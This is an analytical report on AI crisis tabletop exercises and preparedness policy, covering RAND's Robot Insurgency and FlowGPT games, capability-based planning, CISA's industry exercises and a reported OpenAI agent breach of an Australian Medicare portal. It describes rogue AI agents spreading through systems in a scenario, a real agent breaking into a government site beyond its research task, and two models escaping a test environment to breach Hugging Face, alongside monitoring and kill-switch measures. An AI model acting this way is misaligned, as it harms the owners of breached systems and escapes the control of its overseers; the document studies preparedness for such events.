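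In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public news. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the group hears a new briefing and advises the president again. The facilitator then asks the players how they judge their first recommendations. Some groups also "backcast", meaning they work out what the government could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. This is the old "day before" step, which RAND now treats as optional.

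Note-takers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and list the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" (prepared plans) they wanted. The analysts include needs that players only implied, so some entries are partly the analysts' own conclusions. The format also practically guarantees a long wish list, because the organizers ask players what they want but not what they would give up to pay for it.

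Two hours is short for the game, since thirteen players would have about nine minutes each to speak even if nobody gave a briefing. RAND keeps the exercise light so that it can be repeated with many groups.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on the four runs of Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

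A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

All four groups spent part of the first turn debating who had done it, because each suspect called for a different response.

| Suspect | Response the players favored | Position of China |
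|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Essential partner |

The players saw confronting China and cooperating with it as mutually exclusive, because a government cannot easily rush forces toward the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help it lock down infected networks. The cabinet could start a war and lose the partner it most needed if it confronted China over an attack by runaway software. But if China had launched the attack, cooperating would give it time and probably some useful information about American networks.

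Waiting for proof is also risky, because the agents keep spreading. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. A cabinet in this position would therefore feel pressure to respond before it knew whom to target.

The choice might be less stark in practice, because somebody built the agents. Software that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be both a rogue AI and a Chinese responsibility. Players nearly made this point when they asked for ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis and to set up a private channel to Beijing in advance. A government could probably do both if it avoided large military moves.

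The organizers made sure that attribution would dominate the first turn by withholding the culprit's identity and writing a scenario in which the government was already considering both military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. Any group would have asked who did it, but the players also worked out how they would respond to each possible answer and noticed that the responses conflicted. Readers can check this reasoning themselves, so the conclusion that the responses conflict does not depend on how likely the scenario is or how many groups played it.

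Because the players could not identify the attacker, they looked for no-regret actions. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Even these actions can have harmful side effects. Taking a data center offline interrupts its customers' services, and cutting the power to several large ones at once could cause the kind of electricity surplus that unsettled Virginia's grid in 2024. The players knew they lacked information about such effects and asked for estimates of the economic and social consequences of emergency measures.

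In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecoms networks, so the government might be unable to reach the companies and allies it needed. Two groups discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines but could not agree, because the country might need some of those machines to recover.

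Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Their pessimism follows directly from the scenario, in which the organizers had already placed the agents in systems worldwide and the players had no way to prevent it. The despair in Dark Winter similarly followed from that exercise's infection rate.

### Shutting down some machines and not others

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. A general shutdown would stop healthy water pumps along with infected robots, so they asked how to switch off only the riskiest systems. Players did not know which systems those were, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. The list covers whole industries, so it is little help in deciding which pumping station to disconnect first.

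A selective shutdown would require several things the players thought were missing. Officials would have to know which machines are in use and be able to quickly reach the companies that make, sell or operate them. Some of those companies are abroad, since many robots are imported. The machines would need an off switch that still works after an intruder takes over the software, so some players wanted a physical one. Operators would also need a way to run essential equipment by hand.

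Two backcasting groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. A remote switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city would be a powerful tool for a government and an attractive target for hackers.

The shutdown problem is the most practical finding from Robot Insurgency. It depends little on the more extravagant parts of the scenario, since the same gap would matter if criminals or a faulty software update had disabled the machines. It is also easy to check whether any agency has a list of the networked machines in critical services, with a contact for each owner. The players may not have known what the government can already do, since most of them had never worked for it at a senior level.

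### Who sat in the cabinet

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

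Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The fourth run was the only one in which every player worked or had worked in government, which makes it the closest to a real cabinet meeting.

Smith and colleagues often say whether a point came up in all four runs or in only one or two, but not which ones, so readers cannot tell whether the officials in the fourth run reacted differently from the analysts in the third. That difference could be large, as it was between the two RAND divisions that played nuclear games in the 1950s. The organizers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so even a full comparison would not be exact.

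The choice of participants may also have affected the results. RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy or national security, and for others who had shown an interest in AI. It probably found few people this way who think the danger is exaggerated, whereas a real cabinet might include several.

In Two Moonshots, another scenario in the series, players' existing beliefs affected the results. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and a US company then claims to have built it and asks for government support. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the US advantage for an understanding with China. Better intelligence could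 not have settled this disagreement, though better intelligence about the attacker could settle much of the one in Robot Insurgency.

Other scenarios have larger samples. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten runs with 119 participants for a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Four runs are too few to support percentages, and the format's inventors, Millot and colleagues, never meant it to produce them. They did not claim "statistical relevance" for their findings, only that they had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

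### Three European cabinets and a national champion

Players were better matched to their roles in the European exercises. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

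The crisis centers on FlowGPT, a fictional frontier AI model that the players' own government has publicly backed and funded. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. A government can press FlowGPT's developer to block suspicious users. In the second turn, however, a competitor appears with an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and nobody can recall those copies.

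The officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a national crisis. Criminals attack companies every day, and the officials were unsure at what speed and scale the attacks stopped being routine. Without an agreed threshold, they spent time debating what they were facing. They concluded that governments should set thresholds in advance. One might be a certain number of hospitals offline at once.

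Thresholds can also cause arguments, as the agreed crisis stages did in the allied game of the early 1960s. A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a descriptive one, but it may leave out an attack's worst damage because nobody thought to count damage of that kind.

The officials also had no reliable way to assess for themselves how dangerous FlowGPT was. They depended on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and had reason to soften. One remedy they identified was for ministries that fund or buy a model to demand information in return.

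A government that invests in a developer gains influence over it, but also a motive not to use that influence. In the game, ministers had promoted FlowGPT as a national champion, so restricting it meant admitting that their oversight had failed and damaging a company they considered a strategic asset.

The organizers built much of this difficulty into the scenario. They made FlowGPT a state-backed product, gave the government no trustworthy way to test it, and took away the government's remaining leverage in the second turn. Ministers in a country that relies on foreign models would face less embarrassment but also have less influence over the developer. The call for independent testing may be right, but it also deserves some caution because one of the organizers exists to do that work.

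The trouble over thresholds is better evidence about real governments, because someone could have cited a suitable trigger if the officials' actual crisis plans had contained one. Shamir and colleagues also report that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide what to protect first. Each of the three governments can check whether it has such an assessment.

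The officials found specific advice to the most exposed organizations more useful than either a broad public warning or saying nothing. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with potential adversaries. The American players had faced a more acute version of this question with China.

RAND writes both turns of a Day After scenario in advance, so players' decisions in the first turn don't change the second. A cabinet that isolated every suspect data center in Robot Insurgency would still learn a week later that the agents had spread worldwide, and one that handled FlowGPT perfectly would still face the open-weight rival. The exercises can reveal what officials would want to do, but they can't test whether those actions would work.

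### Separate agencies in Malaysia

In RAND's games, the whole cabinet sits around one table and hears the same briefing, so the games reveal little about whether ministries would share information. An exercise in Malaysia in September 2025, held by the think tank ISIS Malaysia with support from the US embassy, came closer to testing this. According to the think tank's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector*, policymakers, security agencies, regulators and businesses faced a four-week, three-phase campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation during a politically sensitive period.

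The players mostly responded within their own areas and hardly worked together, although the facilitators had told them they could. They were also unsure what should happen after an investigation. For example, they asked whether the results should go through the Attorney General's Chambers before the government accused anyone. In Robot Insurgency, players learn the culprit's identity in the second briefing, so they never have to work out how a technical finding becomes an official accusation.

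ISIS Malaysia suspects the agencies lack relationships or protocols for working together, but acknowledges that players may just have been keeping to their assigned roles. It also warns that coordination between agencies usually takes days or weeks, while AI-enabled attacks can spread within hours.

The design of the exercise may explain some of the results. Players ordered investigations in the first phase but dropped them when the next situation report contained nothing about them. ISIS Malaysia describes the responses as largely reactive, but the players had little reason to act otherwise. The organizers acknowledge these flaws. They also report that players became absorbed in the crisis only in the second half of the second phase, and they recommend a full day next time. If that is typical, many of RAND's players may only be starting to settle into their roles when their two-hour games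 end.

### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Each wish list from these exercises is based on a single scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive one list from many scenarios. Planners in defense and homeland security already use capability-based planning when they cannot predict which crisis will come. They work out what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises and invest in whatever helps in many of them. The UK's experience shows the danger of relying on one forecast. An influenza pandemic topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

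The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three features, each with two possible values, and looked for scenarios to fit the eight combinations. The features for cyberattacks are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, and whether the AI acts on its own or a person approves the decisive step. The two turns of the European exercise differ mainly in access, which is concentrated with FlowGPT and becomes diffuse with the open-weight rival.

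A grid like this stops planners from writing the same scenario repeatedly. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier US list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism.

Next, the team defined each capability as an action paired with a target, such as "contain" with "compute", the hardware that AI runs on. The full version has 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs to judge. For each pair, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

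- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

The rater also scores effectiveness (E) and harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. A capability counts as no-regret in a scenario if it is needed, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2. The share of scenarios in which it passes shows how broadly useful it is.

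To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a rater considers isolating suspect data centers. In Robot Insurgency, this might score 2 for effectiveness, because it would slow the agents without stopping them, and 2 for side effects, so it passes. Against the open-weight model, it might score only 1 for effectiveness, because criminals can run their copies elsewhere, so it fails. The example shows how a measure can be no-regret in one crisis and nearly useless in another. RAND's players checked their no-regret actions against several culprits but only one attack.

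Planners can apply other rules to the same ratings, so a government does not have to repeat the ratings each time it changes its mind about risk. A cautious government might count only measures that harm nobody else (X = 1), and one worried mainly about disaster might count only measures indispensable in the worst scenarios.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Coordination seems to help in many crises but rarely to end one. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright (E = 3), mobilizing institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system ranked first with 32%.

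The researchers judged that a government could not improvise most of the 13 capabilities during a crisis. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities and allowed no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of the 12 could fail as badly as one with none. Existing agencies could improvise more of the response to cyberattacks and biological threats, which suggests that the European officials had an easier problem than the Americans facing runaway agents.

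The pilot's emphasis on coordination and containment matches what the exercise players asked for, but does not independently confirm it. Mengesha and colleagues took some of the capabilities in the pilot from earlier plans for AI emergencies, including one that Boudreaux and Vermeer, who also worked on Robot Insurgency, helped to write for RAND. The team did the rating itself and says it treats the ranking as tentative.

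Their most practical advice, which would also cost little, is for governments to choose a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and check what working relationships they already have with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. The UK could start with its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities for other emergencies. The method does not cover when to act, so it cannot provide the thresholds that the European officials wanted. Each country would also have to find out which capabilities it already has.

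Exercises could help with that last task. Researchers can only guess whether a government could isolate a data center within a day, but the officials who would have to do it can at least explain whom they would call and what law they would act under. Smith and colleagues plan further runs of Robot Insurgency, some of which may give players better-protected infrastructure or a way to attribute the attack quickly. If players with these advantages make different decisions from players without them, that will be stronger evidence of the capabilities' value than more players asking for them.

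## Exercises involving AI companies, and what their real incidents showed

In RAND's European games, the developer of FlowGPT was fictional, and officials depended on whatever information it chose to give them. Real AI companies, including OpenAI, joined a US government exercise in June 2024. Two years later, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website, and three months passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office. The two events allow an unusual comparison between what a company had practiced and what it did. AI companies have also begun to rehearse on their own for a much larger disaster, though they disclose almost nothing about those sessions.

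### Reston and San Francisco

In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US infrastructure from hackers, ran an exercise through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, talking through a cyberattack on a system that used AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, the participating companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir.

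CISA wanted to see how participants would share information, how good their response procedures were and where their plans needed work, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA kept the simulated incident secret, which is normal for a tabletop exercise. Clayton Romans, a CISA official who helped lead the partnership, told Axios only that it dealt with "threats we are seeing now".

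The secrecy is understandable, since a published scenario might show attackers where companies feel weak, but it means outsiders can't tell which results came from the players and which from the script. The most concrete result Romans described was modest but useful. CISA learned whom to call at each company after an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to call in government.

CISA held a follow-up exercise in San Francisco in September 2024 to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that already used AI. The exercise simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the purpose of both events as finding ways to share information and work together on AI security incidents. The stated purpose does not show what the players decided or whether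 the second group handled anything better than the first.

The definition of an incident that CISA used in Reston, as quoted by SecurityWeek, covers events that endanger an AI system, other systems that it runs or has created, or the information stored on any of these. This matters for what came later because the definition treats the AI as the victim. Corrupting the model a bank uses to detect fraud would fit, but it is not obvious that an AI agent breaking into somebody else's server would.

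### A playbook without a deadline

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) came out on 14 January, six days before a new US administration took office. In it, CISA asks companies that develop or provide AI, and organizations that use it, to share information about AI-related threats with the agency and, through a CISA partnership, with other companies and governments. They can do so before any harm occurs, to warn others, or when they find a particular incident or weakness. The questions about an incident include how the company found the problem, which AI systems it affects and what the company has done about it.

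All of this sharing is voluntary, so the playbook cannot impose a deadline. A company could answer every question fully but a month late. The advantage of a voluntary approach is that companies may speak more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. The disadvantage is that the reporting company bears the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit.

It is hard to tell whether anyone still uses the playbook. CISA's website still has a summary of it, but the playbook's availability is not evidence that companies follow it. On its page about the exercises, CISA also says it "will incorporate" their lessons into a playbook, as if the document had not yet been published, though the page may just be out of date.

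### Three months from breach to Prime Minister

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an internal agent the routine task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

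Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
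| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and another 29 days passed before it told Services Australia. The government was responsible for the last nine days. The split between the first two periods is approximate because the documents show only that OpenAI knew by 12 August, and it may have known earlier.

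In its email, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or kept access to the server, and it offered to brief the agency's security team. This information was useful, but the message described a "security vulnerability" and arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone started to deal with it.

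On 9 September US time, the day OpenAI sent the email, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the company was working on a formal policy for disclosing serious AI incidents to the public. The article quoted an interview: "Right now we don't have one." OpenAI therefore seems to have handled the Medicare breach without a settled rule for publicizing such cases, though this doesn't show whether it had a rule for notifying the victim.

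Neither the Australian government nor OpenAI disputes that the warning came too late. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to reveal it. The company conceded that it had mishandled its response, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short". The company also apologized and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

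The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examined the government's side as well as OpenAI's. It judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but described the company's cooperation since then as constructive.

### The step that was missing

CISA's playbook would probably have made little difference, even if everyone involved had read it. It is voluntary American guidance on informing American officials, and the exercises behind it treated AI mainly as something attackers might damage. The organizers had chosen that kind of incident before the players arrived. Their choice shows how a scenario can narrow the resulting plan, though nobody could fairly have expected them to foresee this exact case in 2024.

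The missing step was prompt notice to a named person. A workable rule would set a deadline that runs from when a company confirms that its agent has entered someone else's system, and would specify who must be told. With a 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A direct contact would also have avoided the day and a half that the email went unread. CISA and the companies had compiled this kind of contact information in Reston, with OpenAI present, but it connected them to officials in Washington, not to an agency in Canberra.

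OpenAI would have needed better monitoring, not a notification rule, to shorten the 54 days before it recorded the breach. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a newer system at OpenAI that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before another incident, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

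The company made that estimate itself, with hindsight. The Medicare agent may also have worked too fast for a 30-minute check to stop it, since the break-in happened at around 4 to 5 a.m., according to the documents. But even a late alert would have let OpenAI warn Services Australia in June.

The nine days inside the Australian government had a different cause. Staff treated the email as an ordinary report of a software flaw and spent Monday and Tuesday checking whether the flaw existed, while other technicians worked to strengthen the system. This was sensible for the problem they thought they had. The PM&C reviewers found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks but not for an unfamiliar case like this. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider political and legal consequences early on.

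An exercise could have revealed this weakness, but only if participants did not know a crisis was coming. Players in GridEx or RAND's games do know, whereas staff at Services Australia received OpenAI's message as one email among others. To test for the same failure, organizers could send a similar message to an agency's ordinary inbox, tell only a few senior managers about the test, and record when the message reaches someone with the authority to call the Prime Minister's office. A tabletop exercise that begins with "An AI agent has breached Medicare" leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is recognizing the crisis and getting word to that person.

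The reviewers recommended that Australia consider making it mandatory to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself created no duty to report and set no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers also plan a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation to follow in 2027.

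Reporting deadlines could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI learned of the breach by searching through what it described as billions of past runs. If the law punishes companies for what such searches find, some may search less thoroughly, and a deadline that starts at discovery would give them another reason to, since it never starts if they find nothing. Penalizing companies more heavily for reporting late than for reporting an accident would reduce this problem, but requiring them to monitor their agents would address it more directly.

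### Plans that stop at the company's door

Large AI companies have written safety policies, but Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability that trigger stricter safeguards, and each promises to hold back a model that lacks those safeguards. But each company sets these triggers and makes these decisions internally, so in a crisis that crosses organizations, people would be having some of the essential conversations for the first time.

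The paper bases its policy argument on existing policies and comparisons with other industries, and it doesn't measure how companies have performed in crises. Still, the Medicare case fits the argument fairly well. A promise not to release a dangerous model does little about an agent that breaks into a website during internal testing. OpenAI could find the breach by itself, but only Services Australia could repair the portal.

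Mengesha compares AI with fields that have settled some of these questions in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain health threats within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. The staff in Canberra might have learned more from a category such as "unauthorized access by an AI agent" than they did from "security vulnerability".

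Companies have reasons to leave such arrangements undeveloped. A company pays for its own preparation, but much of the benefit goes to others, and vague plans leave it more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players had to contribute enough money to prevent a disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha expects the same problem in AI as long as companies disagree about what risk is unacceptable and cannot see what others would do.

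The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps and conflicts.

In an invented example, an AI agent enters a hospital's network during a test. The hospital plans to wipe the affected servers at once and restore them from backups. The developer plans to use the records on those servers to find out where else the agent went. Each plan is reasonable, but if the hospital acts first, it destroys the evidence the developer needs, and other victims may get no warning. Someone who reads both plans beforehand can prevent this by adding a step to copy the records before the hospital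 wipes the servers.

A company can, however, file an impressive plan that it has no ability or intention to carry out. Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond, which they lose if they fail to act when their own conditions are met, and that companies with good plans receive benefits such as access to public computing resources. Both ideas require an authority that can judge whether the conditions were met, perhaps from evidence that only the company has. Exercises would help if players had to follow the plans on file, because the control cell could see which ones failed. The registry would use the results of drills and real incidents to update its scenarios.

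### What Axios reported about the "day after"

AI companies are also holding their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 9 October 2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause would be a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Their planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on a race to educate members of Congress.

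Little of this is on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that the company does not treat them as inevitable. This confirms that OpenAI holds preparedness exercises, but not that any of them concerns a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi gives no date, player list or result for any session, so readers cannot examine these exercises as they can the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

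In the article's most striking forecast, many unnamed industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which means between April and October 2027. As far as the reporting shows, this forecast did not come from an exercise. The article also does not define a major event, so some readers might count a theft of data from several banks, while others might count only something as serious as a blackout.

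The forecast sounded more certain as others repeated it. On the same day, Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) used "inevitable" in its headline, although the article includes OpenAI's denial. Five days later, the scholar Sean Lawson wrote in a criticism of the companies that such an event "is expected to occur within the next 6 to 12 months". That wording omits who expects it, so a reader could easily mistake some insiders' opinions for the finding of a corporate exercise.

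The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI, but would run into serious obstacles. Democrats won both houses of Congress a month later, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). They take control in January 2027, so it is too early to judge the other assumptions.

As in Dark Winter, the scenario starts with the catastrophe, so rehearsing an attack on the power supply is not evidence that one is coming. The executives seem to be practicing a mostly political response. Curi mentions no bank, telecoms company or utility among the participants, so such a session could prepare an executive to testify before Congress without teaching them whom to call at a water company.

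### Thirty years of cyber doom

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) sees the companies' rehearsals as the latest version of a script used in American cybersecurity debates for thirty years. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. News organizations then treat the worries of important people as evidence that the danger is real.

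Lawson traces the name of RAND's "Day After" exercises to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. Iran was the attacker in RAND's 1996 cyberspace scenario. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson notes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He also lists similar productions, including a secret military exercise, simulations on live television and films that served as advertising for security vendors.

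Lawson considers contingency planning important and acknowledges that political scientists have made wargaming more systematic, but he objects that a company can use a scenario as a sophisticated form of marketing, aimed here at members of Congress. The Axios report supports his objection. It describes executives who know that regulation cannot pass yet and who want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

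His historical evidence also deserves weight. If experts have repeatedly warned of a digital catastrophe and none has come, the next warning needs better support than the seriousness of the people giving it. But RAND's designers generally presented their games as a way to prepare rather than as forecasts, and preparation can be useful even if the event never happens. This defense does not work for anyone who shows Congress a scenario as a reason to act quickly, because they are using it as a prediction.

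The best reply to Lawson is that the past thirty years may be a poor guide because AI has made attacks cheaper. Evidence of this appeared in late 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is at least a sevenfold increase in the daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December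 2026).

These figures are good evidence that break-ins have become more common, but much weaker evidence that a blackout is near. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and less costly, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. Curi illustrates the danger with a similar recent case, which harmed bank customers but did not shut down the banks. A hacker in China allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it.

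The Medicare breach supports a more modest case for exercises than the one the AI executives seem to be making. The PM&C reviewers wrote that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago and are a reality now", but thought the immediate damage mattered less than the lack of preparation it exposed. Practicing the phone call that OpenAI failed to make for at least 29 days would be worthwhile even if no catastrophe is approaching. An AI company could rehearse that call with a bank, a hospital and a cyber agency, then publish how long it took. The result would be more useful to Congress than another account of what the world might look like after a catastrophe.

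## Exercises for business and civic leaders

A bank or hospital that learns of an AI emergency can close its own sites and move its own staff, but unlike a cabinet, it can't ground aircraft or override somebody else's fuel contract. An exercise for executives, investors, union officials, charity directors and local leaders is therefore mostly about persuasion. In the invented fuel shortage described earlier, an energy minister could have ordered the data center to give up two of its three loads of diesel. Without the minister, someone would have had to convince the data center's managers that their own service depended on the telephone exchanges.

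### RAND's games about jobs and legitimacy

In RAND's cabinet games, players advise the president. The Business and Civil Society scenario uses the same "Day After" format, but players "took on roles as business and civil society leaders", according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) pools results from this scenario and a related one, Economic Crisis. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games using the two scenarios, with participants from government, business and civil society. Players had to get through a period in which the economy, social legitimacy and technical control might all collapse.

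In nearly every game, players warned that artificial general intelligence could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has.

Twenty-six games is a large number for this field, more than six times as many as RAND ran of Robot Insurgency. But the players' agreement is weak evidence that mass unemployment is coming, because the scenarios already assumed that AI had caused profound economic disruption. Evidence from real labor markets is mixed so far. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study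 finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

The warning about safety nets is easier to defend because anyone can compare it with the rules. Unemployment insurance in most US states pays part of a worker's former wage for up to about six months, on the assumption that the worker will find another job. Someone whose whole occupation has disappeared, whether because of AI, trade or a change in fashion, may need support for much longer, as well as training for different work.

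Legitimacy is a harder problem for executives than for ministers. A company that replaces 5,000 employees with AI may be acting lawfully and sensibly, but if every large employer does it in the same month, the public may stop accepting the technology and the companies that use it. Each company saves money by moving quickly and bears only a small part of the loss of trust. Companies could agree beforehand to move more slowly, but such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law. Business leaders would need to ask regulators before a crisis which joint actions are legal.

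### What organizations outside government could do

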